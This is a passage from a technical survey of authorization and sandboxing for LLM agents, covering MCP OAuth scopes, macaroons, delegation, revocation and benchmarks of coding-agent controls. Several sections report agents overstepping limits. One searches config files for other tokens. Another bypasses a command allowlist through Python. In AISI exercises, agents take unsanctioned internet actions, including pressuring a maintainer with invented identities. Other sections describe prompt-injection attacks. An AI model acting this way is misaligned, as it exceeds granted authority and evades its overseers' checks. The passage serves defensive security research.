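An agent can also have its own account, as agents in Microsoft's Foundry do. The service's logs then separate the agent's actions from those of people, but the account has the same permissions whoever makes the request.

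With a shared service account, several agents or users rely on one credential. The credential doesn't show which of them made a request, and revoking it blocks them all.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler could choose the file that received its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. When a user chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

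The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorize its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to give the compiler.

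An agent with broad credentials can become a confused deputy. Suppose an office assistant agent's account can read every salary record because some of its users work in personnel. An employee from another department asks what a colleague earns. The records system checks the agent's account, which has access, and returns the salary. Running the call with the employee's permissions would prevent this.

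It would not prevent the copy to Bob, because the misleading text comes from a document and the assistant acts with the authority of a user who is allowed to write to Bob. The fix is a credential that covers less than the user's full authority.

### A scoped credential, step by step

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, traces how a desktop assistant gets such a credential from a file store it has never used before. The process follows Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which builds on OAuth. For the office assistant, with the records on a remote MCP server, it would work like this:

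1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with a 401 error and points to a document naming the authorization server, the service that issues its tokens. The error can also name the scope required, such as `files:read`.
2. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server, usually by giving a web address that holds a description of the program.
3. The user signs in through a browser and approves the access. The assistant's request names the scope and the one MCP server where it will use the token. It also includes a hash of a random secret.
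4. The authorization server returns a temporary code. The assistant exchanges this code and the secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code could not use it.
5. The assistant attaches the token to every request.
6. The MCP server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, was meant for this server and covers the operation. If the scope is too narrow, the server should return a 403 error naming what is missing, and the assistant can ask for more.
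7. When the token expires, the assistant needs a new one. If it also received a refresh token, it can get one without asking the user again.

Naming the server in step 3 prevents a malicious server from taking a token it receives and using it elsewhere. But these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief could still use a copied token at the named server until it expires.

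The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing the assistant's token to another service. If the file store relies on a separate storage company, it must obtain its own credential for that company. This stops tokens from spreading along a chain of services. However, the file store's own credential may cover every customer's files, which makes it a possible confused deputy, so it must enforce each user's limits itself.

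### What MCP scopes can express

The current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, makes several changes to authorization since the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a response names the authorization server that issued it, the client (here, the assistant) must now check that name against the server it expected. Without this check, a malicious server could pass off its response as another's, which is a risk for an agent that deals with many authorization servers. Clients must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server. An older method of registering clients remains available but is due for removal.

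Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of this is new to OAuth. The revision clarifies how existing practices apply to agents and leaves the scope, the basic unit of permission, unchanged.

A scope is a text label whose meaning depends on the server. A scope such as `files:read` can permit reading but not writing, and a server may work out which scope a call needs from its arguments. A mail server could define a scope that covers only messages to Alice. But MCP has no common vocabulary for recipients, amounts or content, and Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse. If the mail server offers only a general scope for sending, a token intended for messages to Alice will also allow messages to Bob.

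Scopes also tend to accumulate. Under the specification, an agent that needs a new scope should request it together with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may still need. If a server doesn't specify the required scopes, the agent should request all those the server lists as supported. This list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but whether it does depends on the server's developer.

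Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records the user's consent once, while the agent may still be acting on it hundreds of calls later. A valid token shows that the user granted access, but not that the user wants a particular call.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OAuth covers servers reached over the web, while local servers that communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the computer's environment. According to MCP's roadmap, many existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers plan to finish DPoP, a method that ties a token to a secret key held by the client so that a copied token is useless on its own.

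### Tokens that can only be narrowed

*AIP* (2026) points out that in ordinary OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope. To give a helper less access than its own, an agent must go back to that server for a narrower token. If it hands over its own token instead, the helper gets all of the agent's access.

Macaroons remove this need. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them as tokens to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, but from which nobody can remove one. They use HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The mail service starts with a secret key K and an identifier, id, and computes

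s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

Each caveat then uses the previous code as its key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = send")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "recipient = Alice").

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last code, s₂. Suppose the assistant wants to give a helper a version of the macaroon that expires at 17:00. It adds the caveat "time < 17:00", computes s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 17:00") and replaces s₂ with s₃. To remove the limit on recipients, the helper would need s₁, which it never received. Adding "recipient = Bob" would not help either, because every caveat must hold and a recipient can't be both Alice and Bob. When a request arrives, the mail service recomputes the chain from K and checks each caveat against the request.

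A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a person approved the message or that nobody has withdrawn the grant.

Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so their caveats have to limit what a thief could do with one. In the basic design, only a service that knows K can verify a macaroon, though Birgisson and colleagues also outline a version that uses public keys. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that the service at the end of a chain should be able to verify every step back to the user, not just the last agent's identity. Sources disagree about whether OAuth's token exchange, which swaps one token for another, allows this. *AIP* says the new token has no record of the original chain, while *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) says token exchange does record one. The standard defines a field for the chain but doesn't require it, which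 may explain the disagreement.

Narrowing guarantees only that each token allows no more than the one before it. It does not determine what the right limits are, and some of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey leave this choice to a language model. Narrowing also cannot enforce a shared budget, because two helpers can each hold a valid token for the same single purchase, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains.

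### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent that can read a credential can use it for a task it wasn't meant for. In one of the incidents that motivated Anthropic's auto mode, an agent got an authentication error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking the user. Auto mode's classifier is meant to block this kind of search, since any token the agent finds might belong to a different task.

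A custodian, such as the separate program in SUDP, holds the credentials and calls the service itself. MiniScope also keeps reusable credentials out of the agent's reach. A hijacked agent then has no token to leak or to use after the session ends.

The agent can still misuse a custodian by asking it to do something outside the user's limits. If the custodian checks only that a request came from the assistant, it will send the summary to Bob and become the confused deputy itself, even though the credential stays protected. The custodian must therefore have the user's limits and check each request against them. The arrangement also fails if the agent can reach the service another way, such as with a password left in a project file.

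Passing every request through an intermediary has other drawbacks. Birgisson and colleagues list delay, extra load and the need to trust the intermediary among the reasons for letting clients hold narrowed tokens and contact the service directly. For an agent, the choice between these approaches depends partly on whether the service can enforce the limits. If the only permission a mail service supports is "may send mail", an intermediary must enforce anything narrower, whatever kind of token the agent holds.

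### Handing work to subagents

Large tasks often involve an orchestrator, an agent that assigns parts of the work to other agents, called subagents. This creates a problem for any checker that compares actions with the user's request, because a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where the user's message would normally be.

Suppose the line about Bob misleads the orchestrator into instructing a mail subagent to send the summary to Alice and Bob. The instruction and the resulting call both name Alice and Bob, so the call looks fully authorized to the subagent's checker. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same confusion in their system of three CaMeL agents.

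Auto mode therefore runs its classifier at both ends of the handoff. When the orchestrator delegates the task, the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote, and it can refuse the handoff.

A harmless task can also go wrong if the subagent reads a planted instruction while working. The classifier therefore reviews everything the subagent did before the results go back to the orchestrator. If it finds a problem, auto mode still delivers the results, but with a warning in front. The warning may stop the orchestrator from acting on bad results, but it can't undo the subagent's own actions, which passed through the ordinary checks one at a time. Anthropic's account doesn't include a separate miss rate for either handoff check.

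Narrow credentials would add protection that doesn't depend on how a checker interprets the instruction. If the subagent's token covers only messages to Alice, the mail service will refuse to send one to Bob. But the orchestrator can pass on whatever authority it has, so the user's grant to the orchestrator must already exclude messages to Bob.

Common agent software provides little of this by default. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for the security company VotalAI, found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. MCP did better because its tokens expire and work at only one server, but it cannot narrow authority at each handoff or record a chain of agents.

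They also built a broker that issues a narrower token at each handoff and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised subagent with the usual broad token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could perform only 1.5 on average, because the simulation gave each subagent exactly the permissions its task required. Choosing those permissions is the difficult part in practice. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The broker accepted a stolen token if the attacker could also present the victim's identity, so it relies on another system to protect identities.

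Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers acknowledge in their August 2026 roadmap that authorization still assumes a person will approve access in a browser. They plan standard ways to recognize agents and to give subagents narrower authority.

### SAGA

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related question of which agents may contact one another when they belong to different people. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider. Each user also writes a contact policy that lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each contact may have.

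To reach Bob's calendar agent, Alice's agent contacts the Provider, which checks Bob's policy and gives her agent one key. The two agents use this key to set up a shared secret, and Bob's agent then issues an access token. The token works only for Alice's agent, expires at a set time and covers a limited number of requests. With 15 keys and 10 requests per token, Alice's agent could make at most 150 requests before Bob had to allow more.

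The limit on requests also determines the cost. For m requests and a limit of Q per token, the total delay from authorization is

(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m / Q⌉,

where ⌈m / Q⌉ is the number of tokens needed. Cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds each time. A larger Q means fewer trips to the Provider, but it gives a compromised agent more requests before it has to return for another key.

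Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with two agents and the Provider on three continents and Q set to 10. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task, or roughly 0.6 per cent for the shortest one, an expense report that took about 28 seconds without it. All the agents completed their tasks.

SAGA was also tested against eight agents programmed to be hostile. It stopped seven, including one with a token stolen from another agent and one that tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long and how often it made contact. These tests confirm that the protocol works as designed, but they don't cover harmful requests from agents allowed to make contact, which SAGA leaves to other defences.

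### When trust changes and permission does not

An agent's access token remains valid even after the agent reads a malicious document. Shi, Du and colleagues, in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, call this a trust-authorization mismatch because permissions stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes from one step to the next. For example, an agent with permission to read email might summarize meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on what it has read.

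They propose comparing trust with risk before each action. The safety margin ratio is

(T_B × T_I) / R,

where T_B is trust in the information the agent relies on, T_I is trust in its intention and R is the risk of the action. A high ratio lets the action run, a middling one refers it to the user, and a low one blocks it. Suppose sending mail has a risk of 0.4 and both trust scores start at 0.9, which gives a ratio of about 2. After the assistant opens an outside document, T_B might fall to 0.5 and the ratio to about 1.1. With thresholds of 1 and 1.5, the assistant would now have to ask before sending.

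A trust score for the agent's intention is hard to obtain because something has to judge that intention. A language model used as the judge would make the same mistakes that permission classifiers make.

Shi, Du and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions are inadequate. They imagine an agent that performs a forbidden deletion only if some arbitrary program eventually stops. No general method can predict whether a program will stop, so no verifier can certify every agent as safe in advance. But a permission check can block the deletion when the agent attempts it, without having to predict it. The proof is therefore a good argument for checking calls at run time but a weak one against fixed permissions. The email example is a stronger argument against them because the permission allows the harmful use.

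### Revocation

A user who no longer trusts an agent at all can revoke its grant, but the revocation has to reach the services that accept the agent's tokens. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Birgisson and colleagues describe several ways to handle revocation, such as tokens that last only seconds, lists of revoked tokens, and caveats that require fresh proof that a token is still good.

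In SAGA, a user can block another agent by changing the contact policy, which stops the Provider from issuing more keys to that agent. The effect on a token the agent already has is less clear. Syros and colleagues write that the token can't be used once the agent is removed from the contact list, but in their protocol the receiving agent checks only the token's holder, expiry and number of requests. If an implementation followed those steps exactly, the token would keep working until it expired or reached its request limit.

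Revocation also depends on the Provider carrying it out. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could silently discard a user's request to revoke an agent. Requiring several copies of the Provider to agree on each operation prevents this, but reduces throughput on the most common requests to about 1 per cent of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps throughput at about 95 per cent of SAGA's, and sending the Provider test requests keeps it at about 85 per cent. These two faster methods may detect misconduct only after an unauthorized contact has taken place.

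If an orchestrator's grant is revoked, the subagents it delegated to should normally lose theirs too, but a subagent may also be working for someone else. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, treats delegations as links in a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent path of authorization remains.

Even prompt revocation cannot reverse everything. Zhou and Zhang explain that its effect depends on how far an operation has got. For the office assistant:

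| When the user revokes the grant | What revocation can stop | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant reads the records | All access to them | Nothing |
| After it has read them | Further reading | The text in its context and any draft |
| While the message is in the mail service's queue | New messages | The queued message, unless the service cancels it |
| After a timeout, with the outcome unknown | A retry | A message that Alice may already have |
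| After delivery | Later messages | Alice's copy |

While the controller waits for confirmation of the outcome after a timeout, the agent may make a new plan, such as sharing the summary through a file service with a different token. Revoking only the mail token would not stop this, so the controller must track which credentials came from the same grant and revoke them together.

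## Sandboxes and other enforcement outside the agent program

A check inside the agent program covers only the calls that pass through it. If the office assistant runs a script that emails the summary to Bob, the agent program can check the call that starts the script but not the message itself. Checking the message requires a lower-level control, such as one in the operating system or the mail service. These controls apply to requests from any program, but they have less information about what the user asked for.

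### Operating-system limits

A sandbox restricts which files a program can read or change and which network addresses it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits on a command in Codex also apply to the programs it starts, such as package managers and test runners. This helps with a project's own tests, whose behavior ShellPlan could not predict. The operating system blocks the code when it tries to change a protected file, so the sandbox doesn't have to predict what the tests will do.

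According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, a native sandbox on Windows, and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. Bubblewrap gives a program a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp limits what the program can ask the operating system's kernel to do.

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could leak the user's private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

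The operating system works with file paths, processes and connections, so it can't distinguish a message to Alice from one to Bob if both go through the same mail server. It also has no record of why the agent acted. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff use Codex, notes that ordinary security logs show that a file changed or a process started but not what the user wanted. Its security team therefore reads those logs alongside Codex's own logs of prompts, tool results and approvals.

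### Codex's two settings

Codex has two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what its commands can do, and the approval policy determines when it stops to ask. Common combinations include:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex reads files and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| `read-only` | `never` | Codex can only read files |
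| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Codex edits and runs commands in the project, and asks before going outside it or using the network |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | Codex works in the project and can't ask to go further |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Codex has no sandbox and never asks |

The `never` policy removes the prompts but keeps the limits, so its risk depends on the sandbox mode. In `workspace-write` mode, Codex can change the current folder and temporary folders, but not the project's `.git` and `.codex` folders, which hold its version history and Codex settings.

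Network access is off by default. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the user also enables a network proxy, which allows only listed domains. The proxy has a time-of-check gap, because a hostile domain can point to a different address after the check. OpenAI says its safeguards reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. In the cloud version of Codex, the setup phase has access to the network and any stored secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

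An approval from a user or Auto-review lets an action cross the sandbox boundary. Written rules can do the same for a whole class of commands. OpenAI's configuration lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. This is convenient, but it risks the problem Li found, where allow rules switched off a sandbox that would have prevented harm. OpenAI also stops its staff from choosing full access and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

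The sandbox covers commands that Codex starts on the user's machine, but not what a remote service does in response to a tool call. For those calls, Codex can ask for approval if the tool is labeled as having side effects, and it always asks if the tool is labeled as destructive. Both checks depend on the tool's developer labeling it correctly.

### Confined MCP servers

A local MCP server usually runs with all the permissions of the user who starts it, so a malicious weather server could read that user's private keys. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that runs each server in its own container. The server comes with a manifest listing general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific permissions within those capabilities, such as access to one folder or one web address. The container makes only that folder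 available and blocks connections to other addresses. The server's code doesn't have to change.

If AgentBound let the assistant's mail server connect only to the mail provider's address, the server could not upload the records to an attacker's website, but it could still email them to Bob, because that message would go through the same provider.

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound on malicious servers and report that it stopped nine attacks. One came from a maps server that secretly switched from Google's address to another. AgentBound did not stop a time server whose poisoned description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the altered transfers still used a permitted connection. It also let through an attack on a database that the server needed for its work.

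A manifest that omits a needed capability can break the server, and one that includes an unnecessary capability weakens the confinement. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Of the 21 developers who gave a clear verdict, 17 accepted the manifest, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent. In a separate comparison, 28 of 48 generated manifests exactly matched the researchers' handwritten ones.

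AgentBound adds less than a millisecond to each operation and a few hundred milliseconds to server startup. Its protection depends on Docker, the software that runs the containers. Its firewall converts approved host names into IP addresses, so a server could reach any other site that shares an approved address.

### Requests from a browser

A browser agent clicks, types and scrolls, so a rule about its tool calls would have to refer to positions on a screen. Blocking particular actions doesn't work well either. In *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent that was blocked from opening a website directly found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

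CELLMATE is a browser extension that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. However the agent places an order, the browser must send the shop a request. An "agent sitemap", which the website's developers would write, maps these requests to actions such as `ViewCart` and `PlaceOrder`, much as AC4A maps API calls to permissions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for up to $50. In CELLMATE, a language model reads the request and chooses from ready-made policies, such as permission to view the cart and to place an order up to a set amount. The user confirms the choice, and the policies then stay fixed unless the user changes them. CELLMATE reads the total from the checkout page because Amazon's order request doesn't include it. A counter can limit the agent to one order, since two $49 orders would otherwise both pass.

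Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's enforcement by assuming that an attacker had taken full control of the agent. Twelve scripts tried to delete projects, steal access tokens and cause similar harm on GitLab, a service that hosts code. The policy allowed only reading and writing issues (reports and discussions about a project), and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. Each attack needed an action the policy did not allow, so the test confirms that enforcement works but does not measure how often CELLMATE would miss an attack. CELLMATE does not examine what the agent writes in a permitted comment or track whether untrusted text led to the request.

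Choosing the policy is less reliable than enforcing it. Three language models chose exactly the right policies in at least 94 per cent of tasks in each category. On shopping tasks that also required a value such as a spending limit, they got both the policies and the values right in 81 to 97 per cent of cases.

CELLMATE made page loading 7.25 to 15 per cent slower, depending on the size of the sitemap. It does not cover WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent keeps the access it would have had without CELLMATE, so website developers have to update the sitemap when a site changes.

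### Checks in the service itself

The service that carries out a request has facts that the other layers may lack, such as who owns a record or whether an order has already shipped. It also receives every request made to it, whether from a tool call, a script or a browser.

Zhou and Zhang explain that each trust boundary needs its own authorization decision, because permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to someone else. For the office assistant, the records service would decide who may read the records, and the mail service would decide who may receive the summary. But the mail service can apply the user's limit on recipients only if that limit is in the credential or the service's own rules.

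### The cost of configuring a sandbox

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use of Claude Code. But someone has to configure each new capability. To let the agent edit a second project, a Codex user has to add the project's folder to the list of writable folders, and a command that needs a new web service may need a new domain rule. AgentBound likewise blocks a server's new capability until someone updates the policy.

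The sandbox may also need setting up. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox on Linux requires the user to install two packages, bubblewrap and socat. Codex may need an extra security profile on Ubuntu 24.04.

Codex's sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises users to turn off the sandbox and configure the container to provide the isolation instead. It warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

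### HarnessSecurity-Bench

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured how much the controls in real coding agents protect users and how much they get in the way. They first looked for ten types of control in 40 agents. Of the 400 pairs of agent and control, they confirmed that the control was present in 205 and absent in 83, and could not tell for the other 112. In 109 of the 205, the user has to turn the control on.

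They then tested six agents, all running GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks. Project files, tool descriptions and other material contained misleading instructions, such as a claim that routine maintenance required the agent to empty a job queue. Ordinary code checked which parts of the task the agent had completed and which of the attacker's intended effects had occurred. The experiment had ten trials for each combination of task, agent and setting, for a total of 2,500.

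The attack success rate here is the share of checks for harmful effects that came out positive. Each control had its own set of tasks, so a lower rate doesn't mean that one control is better than another.

| Control | Agents compared | Attack success, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
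| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file paths | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

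Unlike the other entries in this table, automatic approval removes a check when it is turned on. When it was off, a separate language model answered the approval requests in place of a person.

Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked work that needed the network. In one task, the agent had to install software from an online registry, but the installation would also secretly send data to an attacker. Isolation blocked both the installation and the data leak. A rule that allowed the registry but not the attacker's server might have let the installation finish safely.

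The average for file paths combines very different results across agents. Attack success fell from 100 per cent to zero in Codex and from 90 per cent to zero in gptme, an open-source agent. It stayed at 97.5 per cent in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the setting they used in Codex was its operating-system sandbox.

Allowing an interpreter weakens any list of allowed commands, because the agent can use it to run programs that are not on the list. In one trial, Qwen Code's check refused to run an unauthorized program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which the list allowed. Blocking harmful commands could also help the agent complete its task. In some tasks, an agent without the list of blocked commands copied a secret key into its report, which made the report fail the task's own checks.

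Because all the agents used one model, the size of these effects could differ with a model that follows planted instructions less often.

### A rules file compared with a gate

Many developers put a rules file in their project, with instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compares such a file with an enforced gate. The main version of the file had 278 words, and each boundary test used that version plus a rule about the boundary being tested. The gate was a filter that sat in front of a simulated service and blocked every request on a fixed list.

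Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, which ran a DeepSeek model, each met four boundaries in five small projects:

- a working route to a service that the documentation marked "do not use"
- a destructive administrator function
- a planted instruction to send an access token to another address
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

Each agent worked with permission prompts off under three conditions: no file, the rules file, and a neutral file of similar length. The gate applied only to the first three boundaries because adding a package did not involve a request to the service.

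Dhuri published nine hypotheses and the analysis code before the experiment, but most of the results were indecisive:

| Hypotheses | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The rules file reduces crossings at each of the four boundaries | No verdict on any of the four, with 15 runs per condition and a required minimum of 20 |
| The file reduces bugs; its effect fades during a task; agents pass nearly as many hidden tests with it | Inconclusive on all three |
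| The rules file leads to fewer bugs than the neutral file | Not evaluated, because it depended on the first bug result |
| The file adds cost, but its particular rules do not | Partly supported, for Claude Code only |

A mistake in the experiment's script also prevented the main comparison. At the three boundaries with a gate, the gate was active in every run with no file and every run with the rules file. Dhuri could therefore count how often agents tried to cross these boundaries, but not how often they would have succeeded without the gate.

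Agents tried to cross in 5 of these 90 runs, 3 without the file and 2 with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 requests because they were on its fixed list. It would not have stopped a harmful request that nobody had listed. In 7 of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, the same kinds of request reached the service, which refused them in 3 runs. Uppala's proxy experiment gives better evidence that enforcement works when written instructions fail.

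The file may still have influenced OpenCode. Without the file, the agent used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs of the destructive-function test. With it, no such token reached the service, though the agent tried once and the gate blocked it. Five runs per condition are too few to show that the file caused the difference.

The file also had an effect Dhuri did not plan. One rule told agents to require an identifier on any request that someone might repeat, and another told them to implement exactly what the task asked. Codex added the identifier where the task had not asked for it, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. Results for the other three agents in this part of the study changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Agents can interpret the same written rule differently, but the gate blocked the same requests whichever agent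 sent them.

### Access wider than authority

A sandbox can work as configured and still allow too much. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times across seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

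None of the agents escaped the sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, which also let them contact strangers. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, because the agent used access it already had to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, the agent instead defeats the security controls.

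AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking, and mistakes in some of the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but because these conditions were unusual, 10 in 122 is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

AISI now plans narrower network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. A list of allowed websites might not have stopped the agent, because it proposed its code on GitHub, which is also a common source of tools. Allowing downloads from GitHub while blocking proposed changes would require checking individual requests, as CELLMATE does.

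### How the layers fit together

The agent program has more information about the task than lower layers do, but lower layers can block actions that would bypass its checks. For the office assistant, a sandbox could block all network connections from scripts, so that mail could leave only through the mail tool, where the agent program would check the recipients. If that check missed Bob's address, the mail service could still refuse the message, provided the assistant's credential allowed it to send mail only to Alice.

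| Where the check runs | What it can stop | What it leaves to other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | A mail call addressed to Bob | What a script does after it starts |
| Operating system | A script that changes protected files or connects to an unapproved address | Who receives a message sent through an approved server |
| Container for an MCP server | A mail server that reads other files or contacts another site | Misuse of the mail provider's own functions |
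| Browser | A request to delete a project when the policy allows only comments | The content of a permitted comment |
| Service | Any request beyond what the credential allows | Whether a permitted request serves the user's task |

All these layers can fail together if the permissions they enforce are too broad. In the AISI exercise, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic and a maintainer rejected the malicious code, but both happened after the agent had acted.
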